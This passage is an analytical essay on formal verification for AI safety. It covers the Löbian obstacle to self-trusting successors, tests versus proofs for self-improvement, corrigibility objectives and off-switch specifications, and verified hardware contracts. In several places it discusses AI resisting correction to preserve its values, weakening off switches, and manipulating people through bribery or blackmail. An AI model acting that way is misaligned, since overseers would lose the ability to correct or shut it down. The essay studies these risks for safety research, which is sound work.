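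Melo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to halt after a limited number of steps. They claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable too. This is true if the inputs have a limited length, because a program can then check every input, although this may take far too long. It is false if the inputs can be any length. For example, a program could receive a number n, run M on i for n steps, and open the safe if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but it keeps the safe closed for every n exactly when M never halts on i.

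Designing systems to be provable shows that a verified AI system is logically possible, but not that anyone can build a very capable one. seL4's developers knew why each line was there and could use that knowledge in the proof. A neural network's parameters come from training, so nobody writes them with a proof in mind.

### Short specifications and long proofs

A short specification is easier for people to check against what they meant, but it may not be easier to prove that a system meets it. The specification "never halts" is two words long, yet no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program satisfies it. In an example from Pérez-Acle, the program is short too. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have looked for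 a proof since 1742, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

In general, no program can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, we could find out whether a program M halts on an input i by searching all proofs up to the limit for a proof of "M halts on i". If M does halt, a record of its run is a proof, so the statement has a proof within the limit. If we found none, we would know that M never halts. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A one-line specification can therefore need a proof too long for anyone to write down.

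The difficulty of verifying a neural network depends much more on the network than on the specification. The specification "Small changes to this picture don't change its label" is equally short for a network with a thousand units and one with a billion. One group of contest tasks comes from a program called ReluSplitter, which keeps the specification the same but rewrites the network so that it computes exactly the same outputs and is harder to verify.

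Designers can also try to make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Another group of tasks uses a single network design trained in three ways, two of which are meant to do this. Such training is the closest equivalent in machine learning to writing a program with its proof in mind, though the networks in these tasks have only 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters.

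## Can it be proved that an agent's values survive change?

A proof about an AI system covers only the version verified. If the system later rewrites itself or builds a replacement, people will want to know whether the new version has the same goals. Whether those goals were good in the first place is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. A system with the goal of filling the galaxy with smiley faces could have a valid proof that all its successors will share that goal.

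### What the chip comparison was about

Yudkowsky compared AI with computer chips to ask what happens if a mind that modifies itself makes a mistake. Engineers face a similar problem with a chip that has 155 million transistors, because they can't patch it after it ships. So they use machine-checked proofs, which are as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten.

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". The guarantee would cover the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not the external consequences of those actions. For a machine that maximises expected utility, this criterion is the utility function and the rule of picking the plan with the highest expected utility. A proof that both stay the same would not show that the utility function is good or that the world model is accurate. When a critic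 later described the aim as a provably Friendly AI, a forum participant explained that the AI would prove things about its own changes, rather than the designers proving that the AI was harmless.

He wanted proof because there would be so many modifications. If each change had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the goals would survive a billion changes only 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require cutting the risk per change to about one in 100 billion. Showing by testing that the risk is that low, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion tests without a failure for every change. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way. If the logic is consistent, the proof checker works and the machine model is right, then all billion proofs are correct.

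In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard objects that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on arbitrary assumed probabilities, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good objection to proofs about consequences, but it has much less force against a proof that two programs use the same criterion, because that proof is about the text of the programs, not their environment. Hibbard accepts that an agent can prove things in pure mathematics without relying on observations.

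### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

Suppose an agent uses a theory T, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic and for reasoning about programs. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that uses the same T and the same test for acting but finds proofs much faster. Building the successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that building it is safe.

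It can't get one by checking everything the successor will do. If it could work that out in advance, the successor would not be any smarter, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out. They compare verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with verifying an artificial general who has to run a whole war. The agent has to argue in general terms:

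1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by examining the successor's program, but line 2 is difficult. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that it is easier to approve one of another agent's judgements than to affirm in advance every judgement it might make. The agent doesn't know which statements the successor will prove, so the straightforward solution is for T to prove "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S.

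A consistent theory T that is strong enough for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply cannot prove, for every statement S, that if T proves S, then S is true. Suppose it could, and take S to be "0 = 1". T can prove that 0 is not 1, so it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1. T would then have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that every action is safe.

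*Löb's theorem* extends this to every S. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if T proves L, then S":

1. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it does, by checking the proof. Combining this with L gives S. So if T proves L, T proves S. This argument is simple enough to carry out within T.
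2. We assumed that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Combining this with step 1, T proves "if T proves L, then S".
3. That statement is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves S.

T can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T already proves S. If T proves this for every statement S, then it proves every statement, true or false.

This *Löbian obstacle* prevents an agent from approving a successor that is exactly as careful as itself. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, the agent can't even affirm that its own reasoning was sound before the change. The familiar fact that some safe changes have no proof is a lesser problem, because an agent could tolerate missing a few unusual improvements.

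But the agent can still prove line 1, which says that the successor uses the same theory and the same test. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the agent from proving a guarantee that covers only the criterion, as Yudkowsky's did. Designers could add a special rule that allows any rewrite that provably leaves T and the definition of safety unchanged. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* similarly suggests that a machine might be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its source code.

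The drawback is that the agent no longer applies its own safety test to the most important thing it does. The designers have to judge for themselves that T is sound and that the special rule is wise. The agent also can't improve the protected parts, even if it finds a mistake in them. This may be a reasonable trade-off, but it gives up on building an agent that understands why its successors are safe.

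### Ways around the obstacle

One way to keep that hope is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ includes the missing line 2. After five generations, however, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor that also uses T₀. Starting at level one billion would allow a billion changes, and the theory would still have a short description because all the levels follow one pattern. But the designers would have to choose the starting level in advance, and each descendant would be able to prove less than its parent.

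In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* examined agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

*Parametric polymorphism*, an idea of Benya Fallenstein's, shows how such a sequence is possible. It replaces the numbered levels with a single theory containing a symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number. The theory has an extra axiom: if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps. The reasoning then goes as follows:

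1. The successor, one step from now, will act only if the theory proves that nothing bad will happen for κ steps from then.
2. By the axiom, nothing bad will happen for at least κ − 1 steps from then.
3. If the present step is also safe, nothing bad will happen for κ steps from now.

This is what the first agent needed to prove, so every agent in the sequence can use the same theory and the same test. But each agent's guarantee has a time limit, and the theory doesn't determine how long it is, so none of the agents can prove that κ isn't 3.

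An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. If it fully trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason that the successor will act only after proving that someone will press the button, so there is no need to press it now. The successor and every agent after it can reason the same way, and no one ever presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox and shows that, in one formal model, naive approaches lead either to this mistake or to an agent that can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. The numbered theories avoid the paradox because the agent with T₀ has no one to leave the button to.

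Some researchers have tried changing the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. Any replacement that lets an agent trust itself fully has to block some step in the proof of Löb's theorem. Each step looks harmless, so the agent loses an inference that people normally expect a careful reasoner to make.

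The remaining approach is to settle for a high probability that the successor's reasoning is sound. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that many of the obstacles carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability.

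The risk in this approach depends on what the agent is unsure about. If its only doubt is whether T is sound, and it puts the probability at 99.99%, a billion successors that use T don't increase the risk, because T is either sound for all of them or for none. Doubts about whether each new program uses T do add up, so the agent would still want proof that each one does. I find this the most natural of the approaches, because people trust arithmetic on similar grounds. Nobody has proved arithmetic consistent without assuming something at least as doubtful, but generations of mathematicians have used it without finding a contradiction. Such a record is weaker support when a much more capable successor starts proving kinds of statements nobody has tried before.

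### Proving improvements and testing them

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. If its axioms are true, it never makes a change for the worse by its own measure. Those axioms have to describe the environment, so Hibbard's objection applies fully. The machine also faces the Löbian obstacle if its new code will rely on proofs in the same theory and it has to show that those proofs are right.

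*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any gate that requires proof of improvement must miss infinitely many real improvements. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is better than the old one, the machine has to prove that the old one never outputs 1. If the old one runs forever, there may be no proof of that.

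Many recent systems use tests instead of proofs. An AI agent proposes a change to its own code, prompts or tools, and the system accepts or rejects it based on a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its rewrites on programming tasks. Testing has a big practical advantage, since a system can adopt useful changes that nobody knows how to prove are improvements.

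Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. As in Pérez-Acle's argument about gatekeepers, the proof uses a program that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gate predicted. A gate that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every input can't exist either. Hiding a gate's code makes the program that defeats it harder to write, but that program still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human.

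Time limits restore the guarantee for a measured score. If the gate runs each of a finite number of proposals for a fixed time, it can find an improvement in that score if one exists. But the guarantee covers only what happens within the time limit, and the real score can fall while the measured score rises.

In one example there are 100 tasks. The first program completes all of them, but it exceeds the time limit on every task and gets a measured score of 0. In each round, the next program completes one more task within the time limit and becomes unable to complete another at all. After 50 rounds, the program completes 50 tasks within the limit and fails the other 50. The measured score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks completed at any speed has fallen from 100 to 50. The gate accepted every change, though none of the programs was designed to exploit it.

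Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would expose this loss. Nobody yet knows how quickly the loss can grow when the proposals adapt to the schedule of longer tests. For values, a harm could take years to become visible, and no practical test is that long. A proof gate fails more safely because it leaves the old program running when it can't find a proof.

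### Does undecidability rule out lasting guarantees?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that self-modification makes lasting certification impossible for any general system. He describes self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns a successor whose behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, not on how it was written. He then asks whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

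Under two mild conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. The rule that turns a program into its successor must make at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers anything must count as unsafe and have an unsafe successor. Having the same safety status as its successor is then a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies directly.

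From this he concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can tell us whether its successor will be. That doesn't follow, because the theorem covers all programs, including those whose safety we don't know, as his own example shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it halts on every input, and its successor gives the same answer on input 0 but runs forever on every other input. No algorithm can decide which programs keep their safety status. But if we already know that a program is safe, we know that its successor is not.

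The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it outputs 0 when given 0. On that input, its successor runs the old program on input 1, then outputs 0 if that run halts. A safe program may do anything on input 1, so no algorithm can decide for every safe program whether its successor is also safe. It can therefore be easy or impossible to determine whether safety persists, depending on how the system is allowed to change.

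Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The judge program J proposed by Melo and colleagues, which replaces every output it rejects, is a counterexample, at least for properties of single outputs. If J stays in place and the model always halts, designers could replace the model every night without anyone receiving an output that J rejects. Gumbau Mezquita allows that a small, fixed set of permitted changes may fall outside his theorem, though restricting a system to such a set reduces its capacity for self-improvement.

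He also argues that supervision by other AI systems doesn't help. A supervisor able to understand a general AI must be a general AI too, so it needs its own supervisor, and the one at the top never has a certificate. This assumes that every supervisor is as general as the system below it and also modifies itself. A proof checker is less general than the systems it checks and doesn't modify itself. It can stay the same for decades while checking proofs from increasingly capable systems, but it must reject safe changes that come without a proof.

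Another option is to check each new version before it starts work, which is possible in principle for a fixed, finite machine. The system has to stop and wait for the result, which could take a very long time. If it doesn't wait, it runs without a certificate for a period after every change.

### What a short goal contributes

A short goal is easier to copy exactly, and a person can compare the copies by eye. These advantages are small, because computers copy terabytes reliably and a checksum will usually detect even one altered bit. It is much harder to preserve what the goal refers to when the agent's world model changes.

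Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a machine whose goal is to make diamond, defined by its atomic structure. If the machine models the world as atoms, it can find the carbon atoms and see how they are arranged. If it then adopts a model based on quantum physics, it has to find out what in the new model corresponds to an atom before it can apply the goal. Peter de Blanc called such a change an *ontological crisis* in 2011, and Soares and Fallenstein cite his work as a reason to give machines an explicit method for handling it. Muehlhauser warned about the same change of ontology in his reply to Karnofsky.

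Suppose engineers in 1800 had built a machine to store as much *caloric* as possible. Many scientists then believed that heat was a fluid of that name. When the machine learns that there is no such fluid, it could interpret its goal in several ways:

- There is no caloric anywhere, so every plan scores zero and the machine has no reason to prefer one to another.
- "Caloric" means the total energy of moving particles, so a lukewarm lake beats a small furnace.
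- "Caloric" means temperature, so the furnace beats the lake.

The goal has the same wording in each case, so we can't learn which of these machines we will get by proving that the successor has an identical copy of it. The designers would have to specify how to translate old terms into new ones, and that translation method would become part of the trusted base.

A short goal has fewer terms to translate, so the translations are easier to check, but it also gives less information for choosing among them. If the engineers had added "so that people stay warm in winter", the longer goal would have counted against the reading on which nothing matters, and probably against a tiny, very hot furnace. Terms such as "person" and "consent" could be similarly hard to translate if minds can be copied or merged. An indirect specification avoids listing such terms, but the machine still has to find, in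 its new model, the people whose reflection is supposed to determine the values.

If value preservation works, it also preserves mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein expect agents to have a default incentive to protect their preferences, even those that conflict with what the programmers intended. In the default outcome described in *What I Think, If Not Why*, an AI first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Once it becomes capable of guaranteed self-improvement, whatever values it has stay fixed forever.

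Even after a billion perfect proofs that each successor kept the same values, the last successor would still have the specification that included 99 components of a good life but left out autonomy. Bloch could repair his binary search after nine years because the program had no goals that a repair would threaten. But a machine that preserves its values would have a reason to stop people from adding autonomy to the list.

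## Could something narrower than human values be verified?

A machine that preserves its values would be less alarming if those values included letting people correct it. Several researchers have therefore proposed omitting most human values from the specification and verifying a narrower property that would prevent the worst outcomes.

In an online discussion of whether formal verification could help with AI safety, one writer separated three cases:

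- Formally specifiable safety: people can write a specification of safe AI and turn it into something a computer can evaluate.
- Informally specifiable safety: people can write the specification in mathematics or philosophy, but nobody can produce a version that a computer can evaluate. Christiano's simulated brain is an example.
- Nonspecifiable safety: nobody will ever write the specification down.

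Formal verification helps only with what can be formally specified, and apparently nobody expected that to include safe AI as a whole. But some parts of safety may be easier to specify. In another discussion, a researcher who had worked on formal methods in the 1990s said that trying to specify all human goals and morality in one step would be useless. He advised specifying individual safety properties and designing systems to have them. He preferred properties that hold whatever learning algorithm a machine uses, because designers can prove them before anyone builds the machine. His opponent replied that useful safety properties are also extremely hard to specify, and asked for examples. Researchers have since offered several examples.

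### Constraints that would be enough

David Dalrymple, the lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, has a conjecture about what a safety specification would need to contain. He calls it the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). *Safety First*, a forum post that collects his remarks but that he has not reviewed, gives the formal statement. It concerns *trajectories*, which are the possible courses of events in a world model over a limited time. The hypothesis is that there is a list of features, each of which gives every trajectory a number no higher than 0. People can understand the features, and two things are true of them:

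- If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably survive.
- With technology that science can reach, it is feasible to keep all the features at 0 with high probability.

Dalrymple's analogy is that you can protect your hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The corresponding feature would be 0 for any concert that never exceeds 80 decibels and −15 for one that peaks at 95.

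Such a list should be easier to write than a specification of values because it only has to be sufficient. If a noise limit is too strict, people miss some concerts but keep their hearing. The list's writers can therefore err on the side of caution, whereas someone ranking outcomes has no safe direction in which to err. But the features must also be feasible, which limits how cautious the writers can be. Each added feature makes survival more likely if the system satisfies the whole list, but also makes the list harder to satisfy.

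Dalrymple suggests defining the features in terms of boundaries. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates a thing from its surroundings, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. A person's blanket is roughly their skin and senses. A system that protected these boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside. It probably couldn't prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing it. Dalrymple accepts this limitation.

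Nobody has proved the hypothesis. If somebody found the features, a verifier could prove that a system keeps them near 0 in the world model. People would still have to judge whether this is enough for survival, which is a question of validation.

The main difficulty is that ordinary life constantly involves crossing boundaries. A surgeon and a mugger both cut skin, and people hear lies the same way they hear greetings. Since forbidding every crossing isn't feasible, a rule would have to forbid only harmful ones, which requires defining harm. Dalrymple's best reply is that the list only has to work briefly. He hopes to find constraints that keep people safe for a few weeks while the system does a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, and people work on a better solution. A machine that won't perform surgery is tolerable for that long if human surgeons keep working. But the machine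 would have great influence during that time, and *Safety First* warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

### Five ranked objectives

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes building corrigible agents from five objectives. In each round, the agent can act, propose an action and wait for a human to approve it, or switch itself off. It receives a score for each objective:

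1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and a negative number down to −1 if that has changed.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent said is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: 0 if the action leaves a set of other measures unchanged on average, such as whether the power is on, and a negative number down to −1 if it changes them.
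5. Task: how useful the result is, between −B and B.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 800, 450, 400, 300 and 1. Acting without approval loses the agent 1,600 points, and the other four objectives together can make up at most 1,552. A lie loses it 800 points, and switch access, caution and the task can make up at most 752. Even a side effect that scores −0.01 loses it 3 points, while the task can gain at most 2. The best policy in a single round is therefore always to ask first, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and only then to be useful. The deference score doesn't depend on the human's answer, so the agent asks first even if the human is ill-informed or makes mistakes.

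*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives shutdown commands strict priority over everything else. Its model lets the machine be uncertain about people's other preferences but assumes that their preferences about shutdown are simple enough to understand. This assumption is the main reason to expect corrigibility to be easier to specify than human values.

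Two of Nayebi's definitions are weaker than he intends. He defines the "off" states as every state that can result when the agent switches itself off, or when it waits and the human replies "off". He then counts the switch as working if waiting and getting the reply "off" leads to one of those states. By definition it always does, even if somebody has cut the wire and the agent keeps running, so the switch-access score is always 0. A designer could fix this by defining the off states separately, for example as those in which the agent takes no further action.

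The other problem is that an agent that says nothing scores +1 for truthfulness, just as an empty list counts as sorted. An agent could also ask permission to drain a tank without mentioning that the water will flood the basement. Requiring it to mention everything relevant would fix this, but somebody would then have to specify what is relevant to people.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, for example if the person in charge approves everything. To show that people benefit, he assumes that this person refuses any action expected to be less useful than switching the agent off. The specification can leave out human values partly because the person in charge has to apply them to each proposal.

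### How much error the theorem allows

An agent that learns the five objectives from data will get them slightly wrong. With the weights above, the theorem limits the chance of failure in a single round to about 1% if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.002 points and the agent's choices fall short of the best possible total by at most 0.002. The theorem requires the error to be small in every situation, which ordinary test data can't establish. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is only an average.

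Over several rounds, an agent might break a rule now to earn more later. The theorem prevents this by requiring the margin that protects each rule to be larger than

2Mγ / (1 − γ),

where M is the largest total possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. This limits γ severely. The margin that protects caution is less than the caution weight, w. The three weights ranked above caution are all larger than w, so M is more than 4w. The condition therefore requires w to be more than 8wγ / (1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because they raise M too. The theorem thus applies only to agents that value a reward one round later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Such agents barely plan ahead.

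The limit on the chance of failure also grows very fast. For T rounds, it contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

With γ below 1/9, this is more than 435 million after ten rounds. This is only an upper limit, and a real agent might fail much less often, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about an agent with learned objectives that works for more than a few rounds. The corresponding guarantee that people benefit is weaker still, because it requires the task score in the worst round to be at least B, the highest possible score, and even then allows no error.

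Nayebi also considers agents that a hacker has altered. No program can decide for every such agent whether it will ever disobey, because of the halting problem. But he claims that a fast randomised check can decide whether an agent has any chance of disobeying within a limited number of steps. The limit would be thousands of tokens (word fragments), about the length of current safety tests. The check could also keep the agent's code and its users' data private.

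As worded, this claim seems too strong. Suppose an agent guesses the answer to a logic puzzle at random and disobeys only if the guess is right. Its chance of disobeying is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check whether that chance is zero would also be a fast way to solve the kind of puzzle that makes neural networks so hard to verify. Repeated trials can quickly establish a weaker claim. For example, 3,000 runs in which the agent never disobeys give 95% confidence that its chance of disobeying is below 0.1%.

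### Is corrigibility really narrower?

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) objects that relying on a very capable agent to accept constraints because it values accepting them restates the alignment problem without solving it. The objection is right about verification, because Nayebi's theorem describes an agent that maximises the five objectives and doesn't show that a trained neural network is such an agent. But a defender can reply that people would find it much easier to notice what is missing from five objectives than from an account meant to cover everything they value.

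Even so, specialists don't agree on what a corrigible agent should do. Nayebi forbids an agent to bring about its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this rule, because it may be good for an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. People may also want different behaviour at different times. An AI that is landing a plane, for example, should perhaps finish before it shuts down. The paper therefore limits the problem to certain circumstances, C, which somebody then has to specify.

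*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an agent's existing goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. The existing goal still has to ensure that people know enough to request shutdown when they should, and that shutting down doesn't cause harm. The formal property is short because it leaves these two requirements, which are among the hardest, to the existing goal, which somebody else has to specify.

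### Verified locks and keys

People could verify the equipment an AI would need to do serious damage, instead of verifying the AI itself. This is a large part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan in *Provably safe systems*. They want *proof-carrying code*, verified programs that come with their own proofs. They also want *provable contracts*, secure hardware that checks whether a proposed action meets a formal specification before allowing it.

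They consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Provable contracts could stop the attack at several points. The chips in the data centre would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesiser would not process an order that lacked a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off. Separate hardware would control who could change these rules.

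The specifications vary greatly in difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Every possible sequence of messages that gains access must contain a valid credential. The rule that no program may change another program's memory without permission is similar to the integrity property of seL4. Both rules are about bits, so a verifier needs no model of what people want. Some assumptions remain, such as that an attacker can't forge a signature and can't open the hardware without setting off its sensors. The attack on SSH shows that describing the attacker can be harder than stating the rule.

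At the other extreme, Tegmark and Omohundro want an AI that designs biological molecules to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. That again raises the problem of modelling the human body. They also suggest that the highest-level contract might encode basic human values that all other contracts must satisfy, which would require a specification of values after all.

A proof that a lock opens only for the correct code can be valid and still give little protection if people are careless with the code. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. They also expect advanced AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so better codes wouldn't be enough. They propose having secure hardware check precise conditions for every dangerous action, so that no small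 group of people can be manipulated into causing a disaster. This would reduce the danger from a bribed official, but somebody would still have to decide in advance when a launch is justified.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's *completeness* theorem, under which every statement true in all models of a theory can be proved from that theory. They conclude that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find.

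The theorem shows only that the property fails in *some* model of the theory, and that model might not be the real world. Suppose the theory describes a door's lock but leaves out the strength of the metal. We can't prove that the door will withstand a kick, because the theory also fits locks made of tin. The actual door may still be strong enough. There may also be a proof that nobody has found. The argument therefore shows why a proof would be valuable, but not that every unproved system has a weakness.

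This is still the easiest proposal to put to use, and it would also protect people against human attackers. It benefits most from AI systems that can write proofs, because the properties are already clear and most of the remaining work is verification.

### A specification that doesn't mention people

Adam Chlipala, who worked on the verified lightbulb and compared people to a legacy system, hopes to keep humans out of the top specification. As an example of how that might work, he suggests in *An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment* that an AI should look for things that compute above a certain scale and whose parts work together towards the same ends. It should treat the largest such units in any neighbourhood as the individuals whose interests matter.

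Chlipala suggests an obvious test, which is that the rule should pick out people when we apply it to the world today. Each part of it rules out a wrong answer:

- The minimum scale excludes single cells.
- The requirement that the parts work together excludes companies, whose chief executives have to keep repeating the strategy and still find that teams carry it out inconsistently.
- The choice of the *largest* unit prevents the AI from counting the two halves of one brain as separate individuals.

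To choose the minimum scale without simply picking humans, he asks how powerful individuals must be before a society of them can think about aligning AI. Evolution is slow, so the first individuals to reach that level will probably be only just powerful enough. Soon afterwards, perhaps within 1,000 years, such a society builds self-improving AI, and the problem changes. The rule would apply equally well to intelligent aliens at the same stage.

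Nobody has proved anything about this rule, because nobody has yet defined its terms formally. Chlipala admits that it might leave out children whose brains are still developing. It might also count a supercomputer as an individual. He puts the human brain at about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second and the Frontier supercomputer at about 10^18, so no minimum scale can include the brain and exclude Frontier. The requirement that the parts work together doesn't exclude Frontier either, because engineers build supercomputers to work on a single computation.

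Chlipala suggests lowering the minimum, or counting anything that will predictably grow past it. Either change would help include children, though a lower minimum would also let in more machines and animals. He thinks it might turn out to be right to count supercomputers. That is possible, but anyone who doubts it would no longer be able to validate the rule by checking that it picks out people.

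Even a perfect rule of this kind would identify only *whose* interests matter, not how the AI should treat those individuals. Chlipala suggests a policy of not interfering, measured by how much the AI's actions disturb statistical patterns in them. By that measure, curing someone's depression would be a large disturbance, while watching them drown would be none. He also suggests that the AI could work out from first principles what minds of a given scale tend to want. The AI would then be finding out people's values itself, and the proof would depend on its theory of minds.

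### Where the complexity returns

The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Length of the specification | What its meaning depends on | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on trajectories | A list that nobody has written | A world model that can locate people and recognise harmful crossings | Survival, and safety from violence and pandemics |
| Five ranked objectives | Five formulas, plus the data that define truth and side effects | What people need to know and which side effects matter to them | People's ability to refuse an action or switch the agent off |
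| Verified locks and keys | From a line to a few pages for each device | A model of the hardware and of attackers | Computers, secrets and dangerous equipment |
| A rule that doesn't mention people | One sentence with several undefined terms | A measure of integrated computation, and a theory of what such units want | Possibly everyone, though it is unclear which of their interests |

The more a specification protects what people care about, the more it depends on a model of people or the world. Chlipala's sentence is about as short as a rule for a lock only because its terms are still undefined.

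"Low impact" is a good test of whether a short formula can avoid this, because Nayebi gives a formula for it. His caution score takes a list of measures between 0 and 1, finds how much the action changes the expected value of each, and averages the changes. The formula fits on one line, but the result depends on the list. If the list contains only the power supply and the off switch, an agent can poison a river without any penalty. A longer list would include the river, but the river would then count for less of the average. With 1,000 measures, destroying the river completely scores −0.001. If the score is given a weight of 300, the penalty is 0.3 points, while the task can gain up to 2. The designers could raise the weight, but the agent would then refuse to do useful things that slightly affect many measures.

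The formula also uses only expected values. Suppose one measure is the water level in a reservoir, which is now half full. An action that is equally likely to fill the reservoir or empty it leaves the expected level at one half, so it counts as having no impact. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this. But somebody would still have to decide which measures to include and how much weight to give each, and these decisions are about what people value.

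Mentioning "harm" in a rule brings the complexity back more directly, because even if harm can be specified, the rule has to distinguish a surgeon from a mugger. Rules avoid this most easily when they concern what a machine receives and sends rather than the consequences. "Open the door only for a valid key card" doesn't require a definition of harm, but because it concerns only the card, it also allows the door to open for a thief who has stolen a nurse's card.

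An off switch can be verified in the same way, as a circuit that cuts the power whenever somebody presses a button. That specification is short, and proving that the circuit meets it requires no theory of the machine's goals. But if the machine controls a ventilator, cutting the power could kill a patient, so the person at the button has to know that. The circuit also doesn't stop copies of the machine running elsewhere.

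## How should the confidence be calculated?

A circuit that cuts the power and a machine that acts on a specification of values could both have correct proofs, but they would not deserve equal trust. To compare them, we have to express the confidence each proof justifies as a probability.

### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a company proves that, according to its world model, its machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the chance of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

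P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The company has calculated P(X | A). If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term is one in a million. The total is then a thousand times the company's figure, and it would hardly change if the proof reduced P(X | A) to zero.

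If a sound argument means almost no risk, the formula also implies that Karnofsky's estimate of over 90% for P(X) can be right only if the argument is more than 90% likely to be flawed and a flaw is more than 90% likely to be catastrophic.

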